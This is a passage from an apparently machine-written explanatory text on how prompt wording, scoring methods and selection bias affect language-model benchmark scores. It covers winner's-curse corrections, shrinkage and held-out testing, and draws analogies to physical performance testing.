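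Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises in this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, which GPT-4o had paraphrased from the original prompts, and scored the results by two methods. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method takes the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without using a written reply. For open questions, it extracts an answer from the reply by fixed rules. The alternative method uses a second language model as a judge, which receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the correct answer.

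The difference was large for Gemma-2, a model with nine billion parameters, on a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge. Under the conventional scorer, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, its mean accuracy was 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, but 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 can't lie more than about 0.025 apart.) The rankings of the four open models were also more consistent under the judge, with the average correlation between the rankings under two templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

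Two checks suggest that the judge was not simply lenient, passing nearly everything. Hua and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-4o-mini as judge and found almost the same mean and standard deviation for Gemma-2. They also had people mark 600 answers from each benchmark, and the people largely agreed with the judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a rule-based scorer that could recognise equivalent algebraic expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. The scorer therefore doesn't have to be a language model, but it does have to recognise a correct answer in whatever form it is written.

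A judge can add to the spread. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was 0.020 when Gemini 2.0 Flash marked its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini marked them. The risk is greater when there is no correct answer to compare against. Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 differently worded instructions for judging open-ended replies from four models, and the order of the models changed under 36% of the wordings. Evaluators who use a judge for long answers, such as those about a laboratory procedure, should therefore vary the judge's prompt as well as the model's.

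It is hard to say how much of the earlier spread was scorer error, because Hua and colleagues didn't re-mark the earlier studies' answers. Sclar and colleagues give a partial comparison. They found that 24% of single formatting edits changed accuracy by at least five points when their scorer required the reply to begin with the expected answer, and 11% did when it compared the probabilities of the options instead. Hua and colleagues found the second method unreliable too, so even the 11% may be too high.

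Some sensitivity to the prompt remains even when humans mark the answers. Hua and colleagues found that all 12 templates led to the same verdict on 86% of questions in ARC-Challenge, which tests school science, and 68% in MATH, but only 52% in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Rewording the prompt therefore changed whether the answer was right on nearly half of the GPQA-Diamond questions. The models always chose their most probable next word, so random variation between runs is an unlikely cause. Questions about dangerous skills are usually hard too, so an evaluator should expect results more like those on GPQA-Diamond than those on ARC-Challenge.

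Such changes can cancel out in the total score. Zhuo and colleagues built a measure that doesn't let them. For question $q$, take every pair of prompts and average the absolute difference between their marks:

$$S_q = \frac{\sum_{p<p'} |x_{pq} - x_{p'q}|}{P(P-1)/2}$$

Averaging $S_q$ over all the questions gives the PromptSensiScore, which is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to different verdicts on the same question. If all 20 prompts in the invented example scored exactly 0.42, the standard deviation would be zero, but the PromptSensiScore would depend on which questions the model got right under each prompt. It would be zero if the model got the same 84 questions right every time, and about 0.51 if the right answers were scattered evenly, so that the model got each question right under eight or nine prompts. In the first case, the model can answer 84 questions and can't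 answer the rest. In the second, it can sometimes answer any of them, so a user who tried several prompts and could recognise a good answer would get correct answers to far more questions.

Zhuo and colleagues tested eight open models and found that sensitivity to the prompt depended on the task as well as the model. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had low sensitivity on common-sense questions but the highest of the eight on MATH. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the models' sensitivity more than any later example did. On ARC-Challenge, sensitivity fell even though scores hardly rose. This finding fits the scorer explanation, because an example shows the model what form of answer to give, but the example may also help the model understand the task.

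### Newer models and agent tasks

The models in the studies from 2023 and 2024 are weak by current standards. Lior and colleagues tested five that were among the strongest in early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On MMLU, with 5,700 questions, four of the five had standard deviations of about 0.014 or less, and the fifth had 0.056. On two harder benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and SimpleQA, the standard deviations ran from about 0.01 to 0.07. Part of the spread on SimpleQA comes from the choice of questions, because the researchers drew a new sample of 1,000 each time as well as changing the wording. That sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.01. The standard deviation of 0.05 in the invented example is therefore possible for a model of that generation, but towards the high end.

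Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.7 points on average. Changing the sentence structure but not the words, for instance by turning active sentences into passive ones, lowered it by 1.6 points. Nearly every model lost accuracy, and the losses were statistically significant. At first, these results seem to contradict those of Hua and colleagues.

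However, Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the way of asking for an answer, while Kostić and colleagues kept the instructions fixed and rewrote the questions and answer options. Kostić and colleagues attribute the lower scores to models' reliance on surface wording and possible overfitting to the benchmark's language. The Maslow question suggests another explanation, which is that some of the synonyms made the questions harder or less clear for anyone. Larger models lost more on MMLU, which is consistent with both explanations, since they may have memorised more of it or the rewriting may have destroyed information that only they could use. The weakest models had little to lose because they were already scoring close to chance. Testing knowledgeable people on both versions would help to separate the explanations.

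The rankings hardly changed on MMLU, where the correlation (Kendall's tau) between the rankings before and after rewording was 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for rearranged sentences. They changed somewhat more on SQuAD, a reading test, and on AMEGA, a set of clinical cases, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. On AMEGA, a language model marked the answers against written criteria, and synonyms lowered scores by an average of only 1.25 points out of 50. Stable rankings are of little use to an evaluator comparing a single model with a fixed threshold, because a drop of 7.7 points that affects every model equally leaves the order intact but can still put a model below the threshold.

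More recent models still change what they write when the prompt changes. In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) varied the politeness, spacing, length and sentence form of factual questions for eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model's behaviour changed, and the text of the replies was the most sensitive feature they measured. But they measured similarity between replies, not correctness. Two differently worded replies can both be right, so these results don't show that current models' scores vary much.

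Prompt wording could matter either more or less on agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row, than on tasks with a single reply. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), which tests agents on 29 types of paraphrase, points out that researchers have studied wording mainly on single-reply tasks. An agent that misreads its instructions may carry the error through everything it does afterwards. But an agent can often see that a step has failed and try something else, which a model answering a multiple-choice question can't do.

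The evidence from coding is fairly reassuring. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares 19 agents on 500 programming tasks. Each agent is a model running in a framework, the software that supplies the system prompt (standing instructions) and tools. When the same model ran in two frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands, the outcomes matched on 85% to 93% of the tasks, compared with only 60% to 80% for most pairs of different models in one framework. The system prompts changed which tools the agents used, but had less influence on more capable models.

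Agreement of 85% to 93% means that 35 to 75 of the 500 tasks had different outcomes. Some of these differences probably don't come from the prompt. The frameworks also differ in their tools, and an agent may fail on a second attempt at a task it solved the first time. Two frameworks also provide only two prompts, too few to estimate a standard deviation or the best score among many prompts.

### How many prompts are enough

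The answer depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. For the average, ordinary sampling theory gives a first approximation. If the scores of randomly drawn prompts have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ of them has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and it will lie within a margin $\epsilon$ of the average over all possible prompts about 90% of the time if

$$n \geq \left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

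A margin of 0.01 requires 11 prompts if the standard deviation is 0.02 and 68 if it is 0.05. The 20 prompts in the invented example give the average to within about 0.018. These figures are for the given 200 questions, and a different set of questions would add uncertainty.

An evaluator doesn't know the standard deviation in advance, so *ReliableEval* gives a way to estimate how many resamplings are needed. The evaluator first chooses a margin and a tolerated risk of missing it (Lior and colleagues suggest 0.01 and 10%), then defines the set of permitted prompt variations. Next, the evaluator runs one inexpensive reference model through the test many times, drawing new variations each time. Lior and colleagues did this 100 times and treated the average of all 100 scores as the true score. For each smaller number $n$, they drew many subsets of $n$ scores and recorded how far each subset's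 average was from that score. The recommended number of resamplings is the smallest $n$ at which 95% of the subset averages fall within the margin. The evaluator runs every other model that many times and reports the mean and variance of its scores.

The number of resamplings needed varied between benchmarks and between models. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as the much stronger Llama-3.3-70B, so an evaluator could use the smaller model to make a conservative estimate for the larger one with less compute. Both models come from the same family, though, and the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

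The recipe has two weaknesses for anyone interested in more than the average. First, Lior and colleagues apply the margin of 0.01 to the variance as well as the mean, but none of the variances they report exceeds 0.0051. An estimate of the variance could be wrong by a factor of two and still pass, so the recipe doesn't ensure an accurate measure of the spread. Second, the subsets come from the same 100 scores that are treated as the truth, so a subset of 90 is bound to agree with the full 100, however the model would score on other prompts. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the recipe would stop at about 50 resamplings, although independent draws would need about 96 to meet the same standard. The remedy is to run the reference model on far more resamplings than the recipe ends up recommending.

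Running many prompts on every question is expensive, and PromptEval, the method of Polo and colleagues, estimates the scores from a small part of the table. It borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different questions. In its simplest form, each prompt $p$ has a helpfulness $a_p$, each question $q$ has a difficulty $b_q$, and the chance of a right answer is

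$$\Pr(x_{pq}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_p-b_q)}}$$

The evaluator tests a sample of cells spread about evenly across the prompts and across the questions. A standard statistical program finds the values of $a_p$ and $b_q$ that best fit the observed marks. PromptEval then fills each untested cell with its predicted chance of success and estimates each prompt's score as the average of all the marks and predictions in its row.

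In the invented example, testing 400 of the 4,000 cells, with 20 questions per prompt, would take as much computation as running two prompts in full. Suppose one prompt gets 12 of its 20 questions right, for a raw score of 0.60. Twenty questions are too few to rely on that score. If other prompts also did well on those questions, PromptEval attributes most of the success to easy questions and might predict a score of 0.44 on the other 180. The estimated score is then 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.44, or about 0.46.

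More elaborate versions of the method also use features of the prompt's text, so that results from one prompt inform the estimates for similar ones. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues could accurately estimate the distribution of scores over 100 templates using about as many marks as two single-prompt evaluations require. For the median, 200 marks, around 1% of the table, were often enough, but the extremes needed more. The simple model also assumes that a helpful prompt helps with every question, so it can't represent a wording that makes chemistry questions easier and biology questions harder. A prompt like that might be the one an attacker would want.

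Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on all of MMLU under 100 templates. Scores averaged over the 57 subjects varied little across templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first under every template. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst templates averaged about ten points for most models. A dangerous-capability test with 200 questions on one topic is closer to a single subject than to the whole benchmark, so the stability of broad averages is not good evidence that its score would be stable.

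No number of prompts is enough for the best-prompt score, because the maximum can keep rising as prompts are added. Polo and colleagues suggest reporting percentiles instead, which stabilize as the number of prompts grows. They interpret the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve, and the 5th as what a user with no experience of prompting might get. Whether the 95th percentile matches an expert's performance depends on the pool of prompts. For a hundred machine-written paraphrases, it may be well below what a specialist would reach with a prompt designed for the task.

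If scores follow a bell curve with the invented example's mean of 0.42 and standard deviation of 0.05, the 95th percentile is about 0.50, the danger threshold. This calculation counts the whole standard deviation as real differences between prompts, but some of it is sampling noise. Noise can also affect which prompt ranks first. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changes from one evaluation to the next, especially when the evaluation budget is small.

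## Telling real prompt effects from sampling noise

Part of the standard deviation of 0.05 in the invented example is sampling noise. An evaluator who can separate this noise from the real differences between prompts can estimate how much of the best prompt's score of 0.52 was due to luck.

### Why the highest of several scores runs high

A single prompt's score is an unbiased estimate of its true score, meaning that overestimates and underestimates would cancel out over many different sets of 200 questions. But when the evaluator picks the highest of 20 scores, that score tends to be an overestimate, because scores raised by luck are more likely to come top.

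*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

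Real differences between the options reduce the bias, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. One figure in their article showed the "expected disappointment", the winner's estimate minus its true value, for three options whose true values are equal steps apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction because a simulation error had made most of these numbers too small, although the 0.85 for three equal options was right.

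| Step between true values | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

When the step is as large as the standard deviation of the noise, the decision maker chooses the best option 73% of the time but overestimates its value by 0.54 on average. So an evaluator can pick the best prompt and still report too high a score for it.

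### Splitting the spread

The size of the noise in one prompt's score follows from the number of questions. If the model has a 0.42 chance of answering a random question correctly, the sampling variance of its score on 200 questions is

$$\frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{200} = 0.00122$$

which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.035. Not all of this noise affects the comparison between prompts, because every prompt faces the same questions. If the 200 questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together and the gaps between them stay about the same.

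How much sampling noise cancels between two prompts depends on how strongly their right-or-wrong outcomes are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, half of the sampling variance is common to all the prompts. The other half, 0.00061, is noise that can change the prompts' ranking. It arises when particular questions happen to suit particular prompts, or when the model gives different answers on different runs.

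The evaluator can calculate the correlation from the table of marks. With an average score of 0.42 and a correlation of 0.5, two prompts should lead to different verdicts on about 24% of the questions, or 49 out of 200. This disagreement rate is the PromptSensiScore of Zhuo and colleagues. Dividing it by twice the number of questions gives approximately the noise variance, which here is 0.244 / 400 = 0.00061.

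The observed variance across prompts is 0.05², or 0.0025. Subtracting the noise leaves the variance of the true scores:

$$0.0025 - 0.00061 = 0.00189$$

About 76% of the observed variance is therefore real, and the standard deviation of the true scores is about 0.0435. Subtracting the full 0.00122 would put the real share at only 51%. That would be correct if each prompt had its own 200 questions, but these prompts shared their questions.

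Published figures for the share of variance due to prompts can look contradictory because they divide by different totals. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes to benchmark questions, tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that such changes accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's marks. This measure counts every case in which the same question gets different marks under different wordings, even if the gains and losses cancel out in the total score. By that measure, the prompts in the invented example would also account for about half of the variance, even though differences in their true overall scores account for less than 1% of the variance in the 4,000 individual marks.

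*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a third total, the variance of the final average score. On MMLU, with 200 questions and four prompts, prompt wording explained only 2.7% of that variance, while differences between questions explained about 80%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts. Messing excluded a fifth prompt. It didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off as a result. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70% and made scoring error look like a prompt effect.

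To find out how much luck raised a winning prompt's score, the evaluator needs to know what share of the variance between prompt scores comes from real differences between prompts, so none of these percentages can replace the 76%.

### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that a paper published a year after theirs overlapped with it considerably, and that both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Applied to prompts, this means treating the 20 true scores as draws from one distribution and using all 20 results to estimate its mean and spread. Each prompt's score then moves towards the mean, a correction called shrinkage:

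$$\text{Corrected score} = \text{Average} + B \times (\text{Score} - \text{Average})$$

Here $B$ is the share of the variance due to real prompt effects. For the winning prompt, the corrected score is 0.42 + 0.76 × 0.10, or about 0.496. This is about one question below the danger threshold of 0.50, while the observed score was four questions above it.

If the statistical model behind the correction is right, the evaluator doesn't need to adjust the score again for having picked the best-scoring prompt. The corrected score is already the expected true score given all the data, and the evaluator picked the prompt using only those data.

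$B$ is uncertain, though, because twenty prompts give only a rough estimate of a variance. The observed spread is compatible with a real share of about 58% to 89%, which puts the corrected score between 0.478 and 0.509. This range does not account for the chance that the 200 questions were unusually easy or hard overall. Confidence intervals deal with these uncertainties more fully.

Shrinkage also assumes that nothing distinguished the winning prompt from the others in advance. Suppose 19 prompts are light paraphrases with a true score of 0.42, and the twentieth, which asks the model to reason step by step, has a true score of 0.52. The formula would typically treat about 45% of the variance as real and shrink the twentieth prompt's score to about 0.47, which would lead an evaluator of dangerous capabilities to underestimate the danger. Sorting the scores helps to catch such cases, because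 an exceptional prompt usually stands apart from the rest. In the earlier invented example, the top score is about what one would expect from the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve, so it gives no sign of an exceptional prompt.

### When the best score is closer than the average

Shrinkage estimates the true score of the prompt that won. An evaluator may instead want the true best, which could belong to a different prompt. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of experiments that compare versions of a product or policy, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

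- The selective winner's curse is the winner's observed score minus its own true score. This is what selection bias means here.
- The global winner's curse is the winner's observed score minus the true best.
- Regret is the true best minus the winner's true score, the amount lost by choosing the wrong option.

The selective curse minus the global curse always equals the regret.

All three are easy to calculate if the true scores and the noise both follow normal distributions. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected lead of the observed best over the average is therefore 1.87 times the observed standard deviation, and the expected lead of the true best is 1.87 times the real standard deviation. The table below shows the results for the invented example and for a second invented model with the same average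 and noise but a real standard deviation of only 0.005.

| (invented data) | Real standard deviation 0.0435 | Real standard deviation 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Average-prompt score | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| Expected true score of the winner | 0.491 | 0.422 |
| Expected true best | 0.501 | 0.429 |
| Expected observed best | 0.513 | 0.467 |

These figures are averages over many repetitions of the test. The winner's expected true score is 0.491 rather than 0.496 because a typical winner would score 0.513, slightly below the example's 0.52.

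For the first model, the observed best score is a much better estimate of the true best than the average is. It is a little over one point too high, while the average is about eight points too low. For the second model, the average is the better estimate. It is about one point too low, while the observed best is nearly four points too high because almost all of the top prompt's lead over the average is luck.

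The rule for the general case is short. Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviation of the true scores, $\sigma_n$ that of the noise that differs between prompts, and $m$ the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws (1.87 for 20 prompts). The observed best then exceeds the true best by $m(\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_n^2}-\sigma_r)$ on average, and the average falls short of it by $m\sigma_r$. The first error is smaller when

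$$\sigma_n^2 < 3\sigma_r^2$$

The observed best is therefore the closer estimate unless noise makes up more than three quarters of the observed variance. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of prompts, because trying more of them increases both errors by the same factor. The rule compares only average errors. The observed best varies more from one test to the next than the average score does, so an evaluator who wants to avoid large errors should switch to the average at a somewhat lower share of noise.

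With the noise in the invented example, the observed best estimates the true best more closely than the average does only when the real standard deviation is above about 0.014. Four of the five strong models that Lior and colleagues tested on MMLU had standard deviations of about that size or less. For such a model, a 200-question test with this much noise would give little reason to prefer the observed best to the average, even for estimating the true best. With 2,000 questions, the noise variance would fall to a tenth, and the observed best would be the closer estimate even for the second invented model.

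An evaluator who has split the variance can estimate the true best score directly instead of choosing between two biased figures. Under the normal model, the estimate is the average plus 1.87 standard deviations of the true scores, or 0.501 in the example. Like the rule, this estimate assumes that the true scores follow a bell curve, that the noise is about equally large for every prompt and unrelated to how good the prompt is, and that the questions are a random sample of the kind the evaluator cares about. If a few prompts are exceptional and many are ordinary, the first assumption fails and the observed best is more accurate than the rule suggests.

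Berman and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of experiments. No correction was best in every setting. The winner's uncorrected result was the most accurate when the options differed widely, but when they were similar, the best method was cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose the winner and another to score it. The uncorrected results were good enough for choosing an option, because the loss from a wrong choice depends only on which option the evaluator picks, so a correction matters mainly for the number the evaluator reports.

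Developers can also exploit the bias deliberately. Messing cites research showing that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, before launch and published only the top score. Assuming the variants are equally good, Messing calculates the expected gain as $m$ times the standard deviation of the noise. If one language model with one prompt replaced the human voters, picking the best of 27 would add about 56 points to the rating in a sample of 4,676 matches. Averaging over five prompts and three judge models would cut the gain to 32 points.

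Messing counts differences between prompts as noise because the goal is to estimate a score averaged over prompts. For someone asking what an attacker could achieve, those differences are part of the answer. In the invented example, treating the whole standard deviation of 0.05 as noise would imply that the top-scoring prompt's expected lead of 0.093 was all luck, when only about a quarter of it is.

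### Repeat runs and new questions

Rerunning the same prompts on the same questions reveals only some of the noise. Most models generate words partly at random, so a second run can produce different answers. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so they describe their estimate of the prompt effect as an upper bound. Always using the most probable next word should make a model's answers repeatable, but Messing cites a study in which the computing infrastructure still caused accuracy to vary between runs, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

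If the winner keeps its lead over several runs, random variation between runs didn't produce that lead. The 200 questions may still happen to suit the winning prompt, however, and they will suit it equally well every time. With $R$ runs of each prompt on $Q$ questions, the noise variance is

$$\sigma_n^2 = \frac{\sigma_{\text{match}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{run}}^2/R}{Q}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{match}}^2$ measures how much some questions suit some prompts better than others, and $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ measures variation between runs. Repeat runs shrink only the second term, while additional questions shrink both. Suppose the two terms are equal in the invented example. Running everything five times would lower the noise variance from 0.00061 to 0.00037, whereas doubling the number of questions would lower it to 0.00030 at less than half the cost. Messing found a similar advantage for more questions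 on MMLU. A plan that ran every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as one that spent the same number of calls according to a pilot study, which favoured new questions first and then new prompts.

The most direct check is to run all 20 prompts on a second set of 200 questions and correlate the two sets of scores. The expected correlation equals the real share of the variance, so it should be about 0.76 for the first invented model and 0.04 for the second. Even with 20 prompts, an evaluator could usually tell these apart. The winner's lead over the average should also shrink, from 0.10 to about 0.076 for the first model. The evaluator should compare leads and not raw scores, in case the new questions are easier or harder overall. (As an estimate of the true best, the winner's score on new questions tends to be too low, because the winner may not be the best prompt.)

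If no new questions are available, the evaluator can randomly split the 200 into two halves and correlate the prompts' scores on them. Each half has twice the noise variance, so the expected correlation $r$ for the first model is about 0.61. A standard formula from educational testing, $2r/(1+r)$, converts this to the value for the full set, which is again 0.76.

*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* reports real data of this kind. It used 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks, GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU, and tested three small open models on five random samples of questions. With 200 questions per sample, the average correlation between the prompt rankings from two samples ranged from 0.60 to 0.91, depending on the model and benchmark. With 50 questions, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.76. These correlations give only a rough idea of the real share,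 because they compare ranks and because samples from the same benchmark can share questions. Still, the 76% in the invented example falls well within the range for 200 questions.

The top prompt changed much more often than those correlations might suggest. Even with 200 questions, no prompt came first in more than three of the five samples, and one model on MMLU had a different top prompt in each sample. The researchers explain that clearly bad prompts consistently ranked low, while the good ones scored too close together to separate. When the leading prompts are nearly tied, picking the wrong one lowers performance only slightly. But the top prompt's score on the sample can still be well above what any of them would get on new questions.

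The same researchers tried choosing prompts by a cautious score, the average over several samples minus a penalty for variability. On the remaining sample, prompts chosen this way did better than those with the highest average in six of 18 settings, worse in four and the same in eight. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between samples, so the evidence that the cautious score helps is weak.

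### The same debate in physical testing

Researchers in physical education have also faced this choice. When someone makes several attempts at a jump or a strength test, the tester can record the best attempt or the average. Franklin Henry compared the two in *Research Quarterly* in 1967, and Walter Kroll discussed the choice later that year in terms of reliability theory, which deals with how consistently a test measures people.

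In 1973, in the same journal, Hetherington compared the best and average scores as estimators of a person's maximum performance and concluded that the best score is usually better. The exception is when the variance of the measurement error is much larger than the variance in the person's own performance, which Hetherington thought should rarely happen. For prompts, sampling noise corresponds to the measurement error, and real differences between prompts correspond to the variation in the person's performance. Under the normal model, "much larger" means three times as large. Noise that large may be rare with a stopwatch or a tape measure, but it is quite possible with 200 right-or-wrong questions and a model that is fairly insensitive to wording.

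The normal model has some support from physical testing. *Criterion score for multiple trial measures* (1974) analyzed repeated scores from about 260 male subjects, who took four physical tests on each of two days, and found no reason to reject the assumption that each person's scores were normally distributed. This doesn't show that scores across prompts are normally distributed, and the large effects of single words in the earlier prompt studies suggest that sometimes they aren't.

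The average has a separate advantage when the aim is to compare people. *On the Reliability of the Extreme Score* (Huynh, 1986) proved that under normality the maximum is more reliable than a single attempt but less reliable than all the attempts combined. *Monitoring Neuromuscular Performance in Military Personnel*, a review of ways to track strength and power, favours averages for detecting change over time, partly because testers can't easily tell whether someone has made a maximum effort. The average can therefore be better for ranking people or following their progress and still be a poor estimate of the most they can do.

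Biologists who measure animal performance usually worry that the best score is too low. Adolph and Pickering (2008), in *Estimating Maximum Performance*, timed 21 western fence lizards over 20 sprints each at two temperatures. They drew random subsets of the sprints to see what a shorter study would have found. The faster of two sprints was on average 20% below a lizard's top speed, and the fastest of five was 11% below it. The average speed stayed at 71% to 72% of top speed however many sprints they used.

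This doesn't contradict Smith and Winkler, because the two studies concern different errors. Adolph and Pickering treated the timings as accurate, so the only problem was that a short study might miss a lizard's fastest run. In Smith and Winkler, each option had a fixed value, but the estimates of those values were noisy. A best-prompt score has both problems. It tends to overestimate the best performance among the prompts tried, and it may underestimate what an untried prompt could achieve. The two errors may partly cancel, but an evaluator has no reason to expect them to be equal.

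A score based on the best attempt can depend heavily on the number of attempts. Pedersen and Lorås (2017), in *When Is a Test Score Fair for the Individual*, gave 24 female football players aged 15 and 16 ten attempts each at juggling a ball. The players averaged 3.4 touches on their first attempt and 9.8 on their best of ten, while the averages of two to ten attempts all lay between 4.4 and 5.0. One player ranked 23rd by her best of three attempts and third by her best of ten. Pedersen and Lorås still thought the best attempt was fairer than the average when there are only a few attempts, because a single mishap can pull the average down.

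The best score is easier to justify for prompts than for a player's attempts, because anyone who has the winning prompt can use it again, while a player can't decide to repeat her best attempt. If the prompt's advantage is real, every later user benefits from it.

In *Methods for Estimating Peak Physiological Performance and Correlating Performance Measures*, Head, Hardin and Adolph propose replacing the maximum with a high percentile, such as the 90th, because the bias in the maximum depends on the number of trials. Polo and colleagues suggest something similar for prompts. But a percentile still needs correcting for noise. In the invented example, the correction lowers the 95th percentile from about 0.50 to about 0.49.

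## Searching for a prompt and scoring it on fresh questions

Shrinkage relies on assumptions about how true scores and noise vary. An evaluator who can set some questions aside can remove the selection bias without those assumptions, by scoring the chosen prompt on held-out questions that nobody used to write, tune or choose it.

### The procedure

The steps have to happen in this order:

1. Split the questions into three parts: search questions, which help in writing prompts; selection questions, which decide between finished prompts; and held-out questions.
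2. Generate candidate prompts, looking only at the search questions.
3. Run every candidate on the selection questions and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Freeze the choice, along with anything else that could affect the score, such as the scorer, the model's settings and its tools.
5. Run the frozen prompt on the held-out questions and report the result, whatever it is.

An evaluator who writes the prompts without looking at any questions needs only selection questions and held-out questions.

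Many evaluators leave step 2 to an optimiser, a program that writes and tests prompts automatically. One optimiser, GEPA, gives a language model the records of failed attempts and has it rewrite the prompt to fix the faults it finds. *RLPE* (2026) used GEPA on several benchmarks. On one of them, it used 1,000 questions for the search, 565 for selection and 565 for the final score. *BT-APE* (2026), which describes an optimiser for prompts that classify software requirements, sets aside 30% of the questions for selection and 40% for a single final test.

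The score from step 5 is an unbiased estimate of the chosen prompt's true score. The evaluator can test only one prompt in this step, but may run it several times and average the results. If the evaluator sees a disappointing score and goes back to improve the prompt, the held-out questions become selection questions, and the next score on them will probably be too high. Running five frozen prompts on the held-out questions and reporting the highest score introduces the same bias.

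### Dividing a small question set

Suppose the evaluator can't get more than the original 200 questions. Each question used for selection makes it likelier that a good prompt wins, but leaves one fewer for measuring how good that prompt is. Under the normal model from the invented example, the noise variance with $n$ selection questions is $0.122/n$, so the expected true score of the chosen prompt is

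$$0.42 + 1.87 \times \frac{0.00189}{\sqrt{0.00189 + 0.122/n}}$$

The table compares three ways of dividing the questions. The last column gives the standard error of the fresh score, which is roughly how far that score usually falls from the chosen prompt's true score.

| Selection questions (invented data) | Held-out questions | Expected true score of chosen prompt | Standard error of fresh score |
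|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 0.474 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.483 | 0.050 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.488 | 0.071 |

Moving 100 questions from scoring to selection improves the chosen prompt by only 0.014 but increases the standard error by 0.030. An evaluator who mainly wants an accurate number should therefore keep at least half of these questions for scoring, though a developer looking mainly for a good prompt might use more of them for selection.

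The evaluator can also choose a prompt on one half of the questions and score it on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. This way, every question contributes to the final score. But the evaluator may choose a different prompt on each half, so the average estimates the procedure score for a search with 100 selection questions and may not describe any single prompt.

A prompt's score on a very small selection set can be much higher than its score on fresh questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes an experiment in which small open models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. The program kept a rewrite whenever it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of selection questions. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 held-out questions. With 16 selection questions, the selection score was 13 to 20 percentage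 points higher than the held-out score. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. More selection questions also led to better instructions on a question-classification task, but not on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems.

Established optimisers had the same problem. With 16 selection questions, GEPA's selection scores overstated its improvement by up to 26 points, and those of MIPROv2, another widely used optimiser, by up to 7 points.

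Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the estimated improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Scores on fresh questions therefore also need an uncertainty interval, which methods such as SIREN provide.

Smaller studies give examples of such errors. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development questions right, but one got ten more right than the other on 120 held-out questions. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) optimised a prompt for deciding whether courtroom statements count as hearsay. The number of right answers rose from 19 to 24 on the 25 selection questions, but only from 35 to 36 on the 49 held-out ones. Across 17 of their runs, scores improved by an average of 7.9 points on selection questions and 5.2 on held-out ones.

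In 2021, researchers were impressed that models such as GPT-3 could learn a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that people had often chosen those prompts using many more labelled examples. They tested choosing prompts with only five examples, using nine models and 41 sets of factual questions, with about 12 candidate prompts for each set. This closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For most of the models, the chosen prompt beat the average only about 56% of the time.

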